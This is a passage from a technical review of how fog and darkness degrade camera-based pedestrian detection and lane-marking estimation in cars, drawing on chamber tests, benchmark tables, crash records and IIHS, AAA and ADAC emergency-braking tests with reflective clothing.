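Synthetic fog can isolate single causes, but it doesn't show how well detectors perform in real droplets. Rothmeier and Huber ran an early test of this in 2021 with their car dummy in the CARISSMA test hall in Ingolstadt. The dummy moved away at 20 km/h, five times in clear air and five times in fog. They took 220 frames from each run and computed average precision at an IoU of 0.5. All the detectors were trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The numbers after SSD and the suffixes after YOLOv3 denote model variants, while 1x and 3x denote shorter and longer training.

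| Detector | AP in clear air | AP in fog |
|---|---|---|
| SSD-300 | 0.893 | 0.080 |
| SSD-512 | 0.983 | 0.361 |
| YOLOv3-416 | 0.996 | 0.181 |
| YOLOv3-spp | 0.907 | 0.068 |
| RetinaNet-1x | 0.999 | 0.807 |
| RetinaNet-3x | 0.997 | 0.515 |
| Faster R-CNN-1x | 0.998 | 0.728 |
| Faster R-CNN-3x | 0.992 | 0.526 |

The clear-air scores predicted performance in fog poorly. YOLOv3-416 and RetinaNet-3x scored nearly the same in clear air, but in fog one scored 0.181 and the other 0.515. Rothmeier and Huber suggest that longer training made the 3x versions overfit to clear images. Five repeats of one drive with one target are too few to establish this, but the result is a reason to test each trained version separately rather than judge it by its architecture.

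The density of the fog is uncertain. Rothmeier and Huber state only that the hall can produce fog down to a human visual range of 20 m. They could still clearly recognise the car in frame 150, when it was roughly 36 m away, based on 24 frames a second. If the visual range had been 20 m, less than 0.5% of the car's contrast would have remained at that distance, or about 1 grey level in 200. The visual range along the path was therefore probably longer than 20 m, and the losses in the table cannot be matched to a known visibility.

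In later tests in the same hall, Fadl, Schön and colleagues (2025) recorded visibility and included a pedestrian dummy. For *Environment Setup and Model Benchmark of the MuFoRa Dataset*, they placed a ball, a car and the adult male dummy at ten distances from 5 to 50 m. At each distance they filled the hall with fog until visibility fell to about 8 m, then filmed for about ten minutes while visibility rose to 100 m. They also filmed in artificial rain of 20 to 100 mm/h.

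For the benchmark they ran two COCO-trained detectors, YOLO11x and DETR, with a threshold of 0.5. The fog images covered visibilities of about 10, 30 and 100 m and distances from 10 to 50 m. The only measure was the confidence score. Their summary table gives these values for the pedestrian dummy, to which the formula exp(−3d/V) adds the contrast left:

| Condition | Distance | Contrast left | YOLO11x | DETR |
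|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 50 m | about 100% | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Fog, V ≈ 100 m | 20 m | 55% | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Fog, V ≈ 30 m | 10 m | 37% | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Fog, V ≈ 10 m | 10 m | 5% | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Only the two densest fogs were tested at the same distance, and YOLO11x's score for the dummy fell by only 0.06 from the thinner to the denser. The score was also higher at 10 m with 5% of the contrast left than at 50 m in dry air. A detector can evidently still find a person who appears large in the image after a severe loss of contrast. The 5% is approximate, because fog drifts through the hall and the instrument measures visibility in only one place. Fadl and colleagues chose images that span at least 30 seconds to even out the fluctuations.

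These scores do not show that the detectors will reliably find distant pedestrians. A car with the braking values used above can stop within 10 m only if it is travelling at about 28 km/h or less. Fadl and colleagues report that confidence fell noticeably beyond 30 m with both detectors and that YOLO11x failed to detect the dummy at longer distances in low visibility. They give no miss rate, and confidence scores exist only for detections that passed the threshold. Such detections can be close to failure. In the rain tests at 80 mm/h, YOLO11x detected the dummy from 40 m with a confidence of 0.51 but missed it from 50 m, where DETR still detected it with a confidence of 0.83.

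Distance may explain why the 0.83 in the densest fog seems to conflict with *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin* (2023), where YOLOv3 almost failed on real people at a visibility of 10 m. Those people walked as far as 18 m from the camera, where fog of that density leaves under 0.5% of the contrast.

### Why studies disagree about the size of the loss

Some recently measured losses are much smaller than those in the 2021 chamber tests. In *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection*, Venkatachalam, Islam and colleagues (2026) added synthetic fog to street images from the KITTI dataset and scored only pedestrian detection. The camera detector, a YOLOv8m not trained on fog, had an average precision of 0.43 in clear images. This fell to 0.41 at a visibility of 75 m, 0.39 at 50 m and 0.37 at 30 m. The relative loss at 30 m visibility was 14%,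 even though fog that thick leaves only 14% of the contrast at a distance of 20 m.

Part of the explanation is that average precision depends only on how the scores rank the boxes. If fog halved every score, for true and false boxes alike, average precision would not change, but a car with a score threshold of 0.5 would detect nobody. The clear-air value of 0.43 also means the detector was already doing badly on many pedestrians before fog was added, so there were fewer correct detections to lose. Venkatachalam and colleagues do not break the result down by distance, and people close to the camera may account for most of the average precision that remained in fog.

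Pedestrians farther away are harder to detect in fog because they appear smaller and because their contrast falls with distance as exp(−βd). *SAMFusion* (2025) reports pedestrian detection in three distance bands, in real fog from northern Europe. SparseFusion, a detector that combines a camera with lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), had an average precision of 79% up to 30 m, 58% from 30 to 50 m and 17% from 50 to 80 m. These figures don't show how a camera would perform alone, and they don't isolate the effect of fog. The same detector scored 68%, 60% and 17% on the full set of daytime images, and *SAMFusion* notes that its bad-weather scenes are easier because they contain fewer road users. In recordings from real roads, differences between foggy and clear images reflect the scenes as well as the fog.

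Papers also use the same names for different fog levels. Chaar and Weidl call fog with V = 100 m "light", while *FogDrive* calls the same visibility "moderate" and uses "light" for 165 m. In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) converted the five fog severities of ImageNet-C, a common robustness benchmark, into metres. The severities covered visibilities of only 55 to 110 m by the 2% threshold used in the paper, or about 42 to 84 m by the 5% convention.

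In one test, five small vision-language models, which answer questions about images, had to name an object inside a marked box. At all five fog severity levels, their accuracy stayed within 5 percentage points of its clear-image value. It fell halfway to chance only when visibility dropped to 12 to 16 m, so a test at "maximum severity" could have missed the failure. Most of the scenes were shallow, typically about 14 m deep, so a detector that has to find a pedestrian at 60 m would fail in much thinner fog.

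The same experiment also shows that testers cannot assume every kind of vision model becomes less confident as it becomes less accurate. In the densest fog, four of the five models answered at chance level with a mean confidence between 0.68 and 0.84. These models had to choose one of four named objects, whereas a detector can report no object at all.

Whether dark or pale clothing is harder to see in fog depends on the background. Against deep fog by day, the dark jacket in the example differs from its background by 16 grey levels at 40 m. A pale jacket with a brightness of 0.8 would differ by only 3.6, because it is almost as bright as the fog. Against the nearby road, the pale jacket would stand out more. A wall or parked van just behind the pedestrian also changes the contrast, because it replaces the bright fog with a darker surface. Fadl and colleagues scored a single dummy, so their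 test cannot show how much these differences matter on a street.

The choice of detector can outweigh the choice of training images. On Foggy Cityscapes, three earlier methods that adapt older detectors to fog during use reached 32 to 38% for persons, according to Abedi and colleagues. RF-DETR reached 52.7% without training on foggy images, and training on them added 4.4 percentage points. A drop in accuracy measured on YOLOv3 or SSD is therefore poor evidence of how a car with a current detector will perform. A current detector's good result in thin synthetic fog is also poor evidence that it will detect a pedestrian at 60 m in fog with V = 50 m.

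## How darkness causes missed pedestrians

On an unlit road, low-beam headlights light a pedestrian's legs but leave the chest and head dark against a dark background, so the detector may have to recognize the person from the lower body alone. In daytime fog, by contrast, the feet fade before the head.

### What the camera receives from a dark figure

Low beams send little light above an upper edge, called the cut-off, to avoid dazzling oncoming drivers. If the headlights sit 0.7 m above the road and the cut-off drops by 1 cm per metre, then at 40 m it is 0.3 m above the road, about shin height. If the lamps send 10,000 candela below the cut-off and 300 above it, a pedestrian's shins at that distance receive about 6 lux and the chest about 0.2. Many low beams reach higher on the kerb side, so a pedestrian who steps out from the far side of the road gets the least light.

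In the earlier example, dark clothes at 50 m produced 33 electrons per pixel. At 40 m, the shins produce about 50 electrons per pixel, but the chest produces only 1.5. With a readout error of 2.8 electrons, the signal-to-noise ratio is 6.6 for the shins and 0.5 for the chest.

Noise of this strength hides edges. If a detector's first layer compares three pixels on the chest with three on a black background, the signals differ by 4.5 electrons, while the combined noise is about 7. Noise alone produces a difference that large at roughly a quarter of all positions in the image. As with faint figures in fog, averaging over many pixels could recover the person. The chest covers some 380 pixels at this distance, and averaging over all of them raises the ratio of the difference to the noise to about 7. But the camera may discard the signal before it reaches the detector. If grey level 255 represents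 a full pixel of 30,000 electrons, each level represents 118 electrons, and even the shins round to black unless the camera raises the gain.

The low beam lights a pedestrian's legs, which a longer exposure blurs more than the rest of the body. At 20 m, a foot swinging forward at 4 m/s moves 9 pixels during a 30-millisecond exposure, more than the 7.5-pixel width of a 10 cm ankle. The trunk moves about 3 pixels in the same time.

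Oncoming headlights widen the range of brightness that the camera must capture. A lamp that sends 500 candela towards the camera from a surface of 100 cm² is about 250,000 times as bright as the dark trousers in the example. If the trousers yield 50 electrons, the lamp would yield over 12 million, some 400 times what the pixel can hold. The pixel saturates: it outputs its maximum value however much more light arrives. Saturation affects only the pixels that show the lamp. Scattered light and automatic exposure control do more harm. The windscreen and lens scatter light onto neighbouring pixels, where it acts like the veil in fog, and the exposure control may darken the whole picture to compensate for the lamp. Cameras that combine short and long exposures handle the brightness range better, but they cannot remove the scattered light.

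### How many pedestrians detectors miss at night

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, measured the combined effect on five detectors. They trained each one on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a collection of American driving scenes, and tested it on other clear BDD100K images. They then tested it on fog, rain, snow and night images from ACDC, a dataset recorded in Switzerland. The detectors saw no bad weather or darkness in training. For people, the average precision at an IoU of 0.5 was:

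| Detector | Clear day | Fog | Night | Loss in fog | Loss at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 13% | 42% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 10% | 35% |
| YOLO11m | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 10% | 35% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 9% | 37% |
| DETR | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 11% | 49% |

YOLO11m, the best of these detectors, did worse at night mostly because it missed more people. It missed 45% of the people in the day images and 64% in the night images (recall of 0.55 and 0.36). Its precision, the share of its detections that were correct, barely changed, from 0.75 to 0.74.

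The overall losses that Mahin and colleagues report, 50 to 63% at night and 0 to 3% in fog, are different because they average over people, cars, buses and trucks. Each class counts equally in the average, however rare it is. The night set contains only 22 trucks, but the detectors lost 73 to 91% on them, which raises the night average. The fog set contains 23 buses, on which all five detectors did better than in clear weather, and this lowers the average loss in fog.

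Since fog does not make buses easier to see, the ACDC fog scenes must have been easier than the BDD100K scenes in some other way, perhaps because the buses were closer or the camera was better. This advantage may also hide some of the fog's effect on detecting people. The fog set contains only 238 people, of whom YOLO11m found 45%, give or take about 6 percentage points from sampling error alone. The paper doesn't report the visibility or how far away the people were, so a loss of about 10% may reflect thin fog, nearby people or both.

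The night result is based on 829 people and shows a much larger loss, so sampling error cannot explain it, but the change of dataset could explain some of it. ACDC pairs its adverse images with clear-weather images of the same places, which would make a better baseline than BDD100K. Until someone runs that comparison, the data don't fully support the paper's conclusion that poor light is the main limit on camera detection. The paper's other conclusion, that its transformer-based detector DETR is the least robust, is weak because this DETR detected people so poorly in clear daylight that it can hardly represent a well-trained one.

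Mahin and colleagues also checked calibration, the agreement between confidence scores and how often the boxes are right. In a well-calibrated detector, 60% of the boxes with a score of 0.6 are correct. They sorted the boxes into bands by confidence and computed the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = sum over all bands of (share of boxes in the band) × |share correct − mean confidence|

The three YOLO detectors had an expected calibration error (ECE) of at most 0.022, and it was slightly lower at night than by day. The error rose from 0.20 by day to 0.26 at night for Faster R-CNN and from 0.44 to 0.58 for DETR, so their confidence scores were unreliable in both conditions.

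A detector can have a low ECE and still miss many pedestrians, because ECE is calculated only from the boxes the detector outputs. This is how YOLO11m could miss more people at night while its ECE improved from 0.021 to 0.014. A large number of low-scoring boxes can also hide overconfidence in the high-scoring ones. Suppose a detector outputs 1,000 boxes with a score of 0.01, of which 1% are correct, and 50 boxes with a score of 0.9, of which 60% are correct. The ECE is 0.014, even though the high-scoring boxes, which would trigger the brakes, are overconfident by 30 percentage points. Testers should ask for both the calibration above the score threshold used in the car and the miss rate.

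Children fare worse than adults in both daylight and darkness. For Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, people labelled the age of 20,115 pedestrians in four sets of street images, and the study compared the miss rates of eight detectors. It counted only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them. The average miss rates were:

| | Adults | Children | Gap in percentage points |
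|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 18.8% | 41.3% | 22.5 |
| Night | 37.7% | 63.2% | 25.5 |

Every detector that Li and colleagues tested missed a larger share of children than of adults, so that gap is well supported, but their conclusion that darkness widens it is not well supported. The night percentages correspond to only 71 children, so the extra 3 points at night amount to about two children. The gap grew for five detectors and shrank for three. As a ratio, it shrank on average, from 2.2 times the adult miss rate to 1.7 times. The three detectors whose gap shrank already missed 63 to 73% of adults at night, which left less room for children to do worse. All four general-purpose detectors in the study, which missed far fewer people, had a wider gap at night.

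The most likely reason detectors miss children more often than adults is that children appear smaller in the image. With the example camera, a child 1.1 m tall is 55 pixels high at 30 m, and an adult is 85 pixels high. Li and colleagues found that undetected pedestrians and children both tended to have small bounding boxes. They did not compare children and adults of equal height in pixels, so children's proportions or their rarity in training images may also matter. The newest of the eight detectors, YOLOX, dates from 2021, so current models may have different miss rates.

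### Crash records and braking at night

A missed pedestrian may not lead to a crash, because the driver may still brake. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, looked for the effect of such misses in crash records. Its *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) describes how Jessica Cicchino analysed nearly 1,500 police-reported pedestrian crashes involving cars of model years 2017 to 2020. She compared otherwise identical cars with and without pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB), accounting for headlight quality and the drivers' age and gender.

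Relative to their exposure, cars with the function had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes and 30% fewer crashes with injuries. Cicchino also had details of light, speed limit and manoeuvre for nearly 650 of the crashes. Among these, the function cut the odds of a pedestrian crash by 32% in daylight and by 33% under artificial light at dawn, dusk or night, but made no difference on unlit roads at night.

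Darkness may not be the whole reason, because the function also made no difference on roads with limits of 50 mph (80 km/h) or more, and fast roads are often unlit. A car travelling at 80 km/h needs 47 m to stop by the earlier formula, so the system has to detect pedestrians early as well as in the dark. The published summary does not separate the effects of speed and darkness. It also gives no margin of error for the unlit group, which is only part of the 650, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. The result does not isolate the performance of cameras either, because the sample covered many manufacturers, and AEB systems of those years used cameras, radar or both.

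In track tests, IIHS drove eight small SUVs at pedestrian dummies in full darkness. The average performance of the seven with cameras fell from the highest grade in daylight to the middle grade with high beams and the lowest with low beams. The eighth, a Volkswagen Taos with only radar, did as well in darkness as in light, but it had been the worst of the eight by day. The two best cars at night, from Toyota and Ford, combined a camera with radar, but three others with the same combination did no better than the two with only cameras. Good headlights did not ensure a good result either, since a Toyota C-HR with headlights rated poor beat every other model on low beams.

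Newer cars brake better at night, though not reliably. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) repeated the US motoring organisation's 2019 night test, in which cars approach a crossing adult dummy at 40 km/h, with current versions of the same four models. In 2019 no car avoided the dummy at night, which fits Cicchino's finding for cars of that age. In 2025 the cars avoided it in 60% of cases, with large differences between models. IIHS has since extended its pedestrian ratings to vans and heavy pickups. Jalopnik's *IIHS Launches New Attack In War To Make Heavy-Duty Trucks* lists two of these vehicles as poor and four as marginal, but it does not separate day and night results, so it does not show whether performance on unlit roads has changed.

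### When brighter clothing makes detection worse

If lack of light were the only problem, any clothing that returns more light to the camera should help. Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested this for IIHS in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, using a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. Each car approached a crosswalk at 25 mph (40 km/h) while an adult dummy crossed from the near or the far side. The dummy wore white clothes, plain black clothes, or black clothes with either a reflective running jacket or reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The light level at the crosswalk was 0, 10 or 20 lux, measured 1.5 m above the ground. The cars used low beams, except in an extra set of runs with high beams, no crosswalk lighting and the dummy in black.

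The crosswalk lighting should matter most for the upper body. From 40 km/h, a car needs about 14 m to stop, which puts the camera 16 m from the dummy. At that distance, the chest is above the headlight cut-off and gets 1.2 lux in the earlier example. Adding 20 lux from the crosswalk lighting gives it about 18 times as much light.

The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its runs, the Mazda in 88% and the Subaru in 2%. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average speed reductions for each outfit:

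| Car and crosswalk light | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White | Black, high beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, unlit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% | not tested |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% | not tested |
| Mazda, unlit | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% | 68% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% | not tested |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% | not tested |

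High beams and 20 lux of crosswalk lighting each made both cars brake harder when the dummy wore black. This pattern did not hold for the other outfits. Kidd and Spivey saw no evidence that more road lighting made braking worse, but the Honda's average for white clothing fell from 95% at 10 lux to 62% at 20 lux. That drop could be due to chance, since there were no more than three runs per crossing direction.

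The Subaru stopped in time in every condition except one, in which the dummy wore strips under 10 lux and the average speed reduction was 82%. IIHS says the car slowed by more than 80% even in the run that ended in a collision, but the published numbers suggest that it slowed by only about 10% and hit the dummy at roughly 36 km/h. The Subaru made 53 runs, which fits two in each of the 26 conditions plus one repeat. If the repeat was in the failed condition, the 82% is an average of five runs, because Kidd and Spivey pooled the two crossing directions. With four full stops, the average is 82% only if the car slowed by about 10% in the collision run. The Subaru's overall average of 98% is consistent with this.

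All three cars have at least one forward camera and two also have radar, but Kidd and Spivey do not say which two. IIHS's 2022 tests list a 2019 Forester with cameras only and a 2020 CR-V with a camera and radar. If both models still had those sensors in 2023, the Mazda is the other car with radar, and the Subaru, the best of the three, used only cameras. Radar does not depend on light or clothing colour, so the Honda's complete failure with reflective clothing suggests that its system would not brake on a radar echo alone. The Honda had earned the second-highest grade, "advanced", in IIHS's night rating, but the dummies in that test wear black shirts and blue trousers, so a good grade is little guide to how a car responds to other clothing.

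Kidd and Spivey suspect that the reflective strips break up the human outline. The strips reflect the headlights back towards the lamps, close to the camera's line of sight, and appear in the image as separate bright bars with near-black cloth between them. Human drivers recognise a walking person from the way such bars move, but a detector trained on whole bodies may miss the pedestrian. The strips in this test were on black cloth, and Kidd and Spivey left open whether the bright fabric of real workwear would keep the outline visible.

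AAA tested real workwear, a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective bands. By day, the clothing did not worsen detection and sometimes improved it. At night, its effect ranged from better avoidance in some cars to a complete loss of detection in others.

The German motoring club ADAC found a similar result in 2026 with six newer cars: a Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra. For each car and scenario, testers first found the highest speed at which the car avoided a dummy without reflective clothing at night, then repeated the run at that speed with reflective clothing on the dummy. All six cars stopped for an adult in an ordinary high-visibility vest, but almost all missed an adult in standard reflective workwear or braked too late. All had stopped for a child in dark clothes, but almost all failed when the child wore reflective clothing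 and a school bag. Only the Mercedes detected such a child running out from behind a parked car. Blick's *Notbremsassistenten versagen bei Warnkleidung* reports that the Mercedes also braked too late for the adult in workwear.

ADAC's method is strict because it tests cars at their limit, with no margin, so even a slightly later detection ends in a collision. The results therefore cannot show how the cars would do at lower speeds. The lack of margin explains some of the late braking, but not the runs in which a car failed to recognise the dummy at all.

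dpa-AFX's *Notbremssystem übersieht Kinder in Warnkleidung* reports that ADAC's experts suspect reflective strips close to the ground confuse the software that classifies road users, and that cameras and other sensors are not the main problem. The results fit this fairly well. The vest, which has reflective material only on the trunk, caused no failures, while workwear trousers and the IIHS strips put it on the legs. The Mazda also braked for the reflective jacket but not for the strips, although the Honda failed with both. Repeating the runs with only the leg strips covered would test the suspicion directly.

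## How fog and darkness distort lane-marking estimates

In fog or darkness, pedestrian detectors mostly fail by missing pedestrians. Lane estimators can miss lane markings too, but they can also output a smooth, high-confidence line in the wrong place, which the car then follows.

### Paint seen almost edge-on

A marking lies flat on the road, so its image shrinks faster with distance than a pedestrian's. Its width follows the same projection rule as a pedestrian's height, but the height of a dash in the image is

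height in pixels = f·h·(1/d − 1/(d + ℓ))

where f is the focal length in pixels, h the camera's height above the road, d the distance to the near end of the dash and ℓ its length. Far ahead, this is roughly f·h·ℓ/d². Doubling the distance therefore leaves a dash about an eighth of its pixels, while a pedestrian keeps a quarter.

The table assumes a camera with a focal length of 1,200 pixels, mounted 1.4 m above the road. This camera is slightly wider-angled than the one in the earlier example. The table also assumes that the line is 15 cm wide and its dashes are 3 m long.

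| Distance | 10 m | 20 m | 30 m | 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the line | 18 pixels | 9 pixels | 6 pixels | 3.6 pixels |
| Height of a dash | 39 pixels | 11 pixels | 5 pixels | 1.9 pixels |
| Contrast left by day, V = 100 m | 74% | 55% | 41% | 22% |
| Contrast left by day, V = 50 m | 55% | 30% | 17% | 5% |

At 50 m the whole dash covers about 7 pixels, while an adult is 41 pixels tall. If the software reduces the image from 1,920 to 800 pixels across, the dash becomes 1.5 pixels wide and less than 1 pixel tall. A solid line is easier to find because it covers about 100 pixels between 30 and 50 m, about four times as many as a broken line with the American dash pattern.

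Lane markings also have a less favourable background than pedestrians. A pedestrian's head can stand out against deep fog, but the camera always sees paint against road at the same distance. Suppose the paint has a brightness of 0.6, the road 0.3 and the fog 1, with 1 corresponding to grey level 200. In clear air, the paint is then 60 grey levels brighter than the road. At 50 m, the difference falls to 13 levels in fog with V = 100 m and 3 levels with V = 50 m.

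### Markings under headlights

On an unlit road at night, the camera sees a marking mainly by the headlight light that the marking returns. Road paint contains small glass beads that send light back towards the lamps, close to the camera's line of sight. Engineers describe this with the coefficient of retroreflected luminance R_L, which gives the brightness of the paint as

L = R_L·I/d²

for headlights of intensity I at distance d. Assume a coefficient of 100 millicandela per square metre per lux for the paint, 20 for the asphalt, and headlights of 10,000 candela. At 50 m, the paint then has a brightness of 0.4 candela per square metre and the asphalt 0.08. Dark clothing that scatters a tenth of the light evenly reaches only 0.13.

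Low beams also light lane markings better than they light pedestrians. With the headlight cut-off assumed earlier, the full beam reaches the road surface out to 70 m. On a clear night, near markings therefore have strong contrast and those beyond the beam disappear fairly abruptly, while in daytime fog the whole line is weaker and fades gradually with distance. Night fog weakens the near markings too, because the headlight's light crosses the fog twice and some of it scatters back into the camera, as described earlier.

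The glass beads in lane paint return less light when they are worn or covered by a film of water, which fog can leave on the road. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites track and road tests in which the paint's retroreflectivity, its contrast with the pavement, and rain all affected lane detection.

### Four kinds of lane estimator

Sato sorts lane estimators into four kinds by the form in which they output a line. The fog tests score a line only as right or wrong, so the failures given here for each kind are inferences from how that kind works.

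A segmentation estimator classifies every pixel as line or background, and a second program joins the line pixels into curves. SCNN, an early example, passes information along the rows and columns of the image to bridge breaks in a line. When fog or darkness makes distant dashes too faint, the estimator classifies their pixels as background, and the line has gaps or ends early. The software that uses the curves can at least detect that part of the line is missing, unless the second program has joined pieces of two different lines.

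Anchor-based estimators, such as LaneATT and CLRNet, start from preset straight lines across the image, called anchors. For each anchor, the network outputs a confidence score and a series of sideways offsets that bend the anchor onto the marking. Like lane markings, kerbs and repair seams are long, thin and roughly parallel to the lane. If fog or wear reduces the paint's contrast more than the seam's, the estimator may output a smooth line along the seam.

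Row-wise estimators divide selected image rows into cells and pick the cell in each row most likely to contain the line. UFLD, a fast estimator of this kind, was trained with a penalty for lines that are not continuous and smooth. Some cell always has the highest probability, even when the evidence is weak, so the likely error is a plausible line where no paint is visible. Some designs reduce this risk by separately estimating which rows the line passes through.

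A curve-fitting estimator outputs the coefficients of a curve, for example

y(x) = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + c₃x³

where y is the sideways position at distance x. Small errors in the coefficients can move the far end of the curve a long way. Suppose a parabola passes through estimated points at 10, 20 and 30 m, and only the point at 30 m is wrong, by 10 cm. At 50 m, the parabola is 60 cm off. A visible dash at 50 m would have held the curve in place, so the curve may swing from one picture to the next when fog hides that dash. Networks such as PolyLaneNet output the coefficients directly, without fitting separate points, but they too have nothing to fix the far end once the distant paint disappears.

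Like row-wise estimators, other lane detectors probably also predict lines where no paint is visible, because benchmarks reward such predictions. In CULane's "no line" scenes, for example, detectors still score points for finding labelled lanes. Synthetic fog has a similar effect if it hides the paint but the labels remain in the dataset.

### Shadows, seams and reflections mistaken for lines

The closest measurements of false lines come from a test without fog. In *LanEvil*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the CARLA simulator to add 14 types of misleading feature to road scenes, in four groups: road damage (including repairs, tyre marks and guard rails), traffic that hides the lines, shadows, and reflections. They trained five estimators on 40,000 images without these features and tested them on 50,292 images from matching scenes with and without the features. The fifth estimator,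 GANet, is of another kind, which finds individual points and groups them into lines.

| Estimator | Kind | F1 without the features | F1 with them | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | segmentation | 49.19% | 37.71% | 23% |
| LaneATT | anchor-based | 53.80% | 42.95% | 20% |
| UFLD | row-wise | 31.65% | 23.57% | 26% |
| BezierLaneNet | curve-fitting | 47.95% | 39.49% | 18% |
| GANet | keypoint | 83.25% | 68.64% | 18% |

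GANet lost the most percentage points and UFLD the fewest, but UFLD lost the largest share of its original score. The table therefore does not show which kind is most robust.

Road damage lowered F1 by an average of 3.8 points, so estimators seem to mistake seams and tyre marks for lane markings fairly rarely when the real paint is clear. Fog could increase these mistakes by making the paint look fainter. The paper ranks shadows as the greatest threat, and they did reduce accuracy the most, but reflections lowered F1 slightly more, by an average of 12.8 points against 12.4 for shadows. Reflections matter at night, when street lamps can cast long bright streaks on a wet road.

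LaneATT's accuracy fell more on real images than in simulation. On 1,400 photographs with the same types of feature, it fell by 7.5 points for road damage, 12.8 for reflections and 13.6 for shadows. The sizes of the drops are not directly comparable with those in simulation, because the LaneATT model tested on photographs had a larger network and had trained on TuSimple.

### Night scores on CULane

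*DiffusionLane* (2025) lists separate F1 scores for "normal" and night scenes in CULane for about 20 lane detectors. It also proposes its own detector, which scores highest on both. The table shows a selection of these detectors, using the best listed version of each.

| Detector | F1, normal | F1, night |
|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 90.60% | 66.10% |
| UFLD | 90.70% | 66.70% |
| LaneATT | 91.74% | 70.81% |
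| CondLaneNet | 93.38% | 73.92% |
| CLRNet | 93.49% | 75.02% |
| CLRerNet | 94.02% | 76.53% |
| DiffusionLane | 94.15% | 76.87% |

If misses and false alarms are equally common, the best detector misses about 6% of the lines in normal scenes and 23% at night. Its shortfall from a perfect score is 38% smaller than that of SCNN, a 2018 detector, in normal scenes and 32% smaller at night. Both results have improved over seven years, but the relative gap between them has not narrowed.

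Darkness may not account for the whole gap, because "normal" is the easiest category and night streets can also be crowded or curved. The night score is only 4.5 points below the same detector's score over all of CULane, 81.32%. *PoseDriver* (2026) reports a similar pattern on another benchmark, where its medium-sized model scored an F1 of 63.6% overall, 61.0% at night and 58.3% in extreme weather.

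These scores also miss most errors on the distant road. With the example camera, the stretch from 8 to 100 m takes up 193 image rows, but the part beyond 30 m takes up only 39 of them. An estimate that is exact up to 30 m and completely wrong from there to 100 m would still have an IoU of about 0.66 with the true stripe. CULane's rule would count it as correct, even though fog hides the distant part of the line first.

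### FoggyLane: a lane test in real fog

Zhang, Ma and colleagues built the FoggyLane dataset for *A Robust Real-Time Lane Detection Method with Fog-Enhanced Feature Fusion* (2025) because existing lane datasets contained no dedicated fog images. The dataset has 1,423 real photographs, of which 1,086 come from their own drives in Suzhou, Urumqi and elsewhere in China and 337 come from two YouTube videos. The scenes fall into six types: normal, arrow, crowd, curve, night and crossroad. Two-thirds of the images are used for training and the rest, about 474, for testing.

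They also added synthetic fog to the CULane and TuSimple benchmarks to create FoggyCULane and FoggyTusimple. FoggyCULane keeps CULane's 88,880 training and 34,680 test images, and FoggyTusimple has 2,782 test images. They trained existing estimators and their own network on the foggy images. The table gives the F1 score, in percent, of each estimator's best version on each dataset.

| Estimator | Kind | FoggyLane | FoggyCULane | FoggyTusimple |
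|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | segmentation | 84.01 | 72.94 | 94.64 |
| RESA | segmentation | 86.24 | 75.19 | 95.51 |
| HWLane | segmentation | 91.99 | 74.61 | 95.54 |
| LaneATT | anchor-based | 86.25 | 76.16 | 96.15 |
| FLAMNet | anchor-based | 91.16 | 78.77 | 96.52 |
| PolarRCNN | anchor-based | 91.07 | 79.13 | 96.37 |
| CLRNet | anchor-based | 92.09 | 79.04 | 96.48 |
| UFLD | row-wise | 82.75 | 70.13 | 95.05 |
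| CondLaneNet | row-wise | 91.54 | 77.90 | 96.03 |
| LSTR | curve-fitting | 83.79 | 65.64 | 94.70 |
| DBNet | curve-fitting | 90.02 | 71.87 | 95.71 |
| New network, small | row-wise | 92.34 | 78.66 | 96.63 |
| New network, large | row-wise | 95.04 | 79.85 | 96.95 |

Scores on FoggyLane vary more among estimators of the same kind than between the best of each kind. UFLD and CondLaneNet are both row-wise, but their scores are nearly 9 points apart, while the best existing estimator of each kind scores between 90 and 92%. A buyer therefore can't judge how well an estimator works in fog from its kind alone.

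The new network adds three modules to a row-wise design:

- The global feature fusion module changes the last stage of the image-processing network, which otherwise compares regions only within small windows. With the module, every region can contribute information about every other, so clear parts of the road can help to interpret faint ones.
- The kernel feature fusion module links the estimates for separate lines. The network finds each line's starting point and generates a set of filter weights to trace that line. The module combines information from these sets, so a visible line can help to place a faint neighbour.
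- The low-level edge enhancement module trains an early stage of the network to reproduce edges, using the labels to restore lane edges that fog has erased. It works only during training and adds no computing time in the car.

To measure each module's contribution, Zhang, Ma and colleagues added them one after another to the small version:

| Version | F1 on FoggyLane | F1 on FoggyCULane |
|---|---|---|
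| Without the modules | 90.36% | 77.85% |
| With global fusion | 91.43% | 78.26% |
| With kernel fusion as well | 92.06% | 78.52% |
| With edge enhancement as well | 92.34% | 78.66% |

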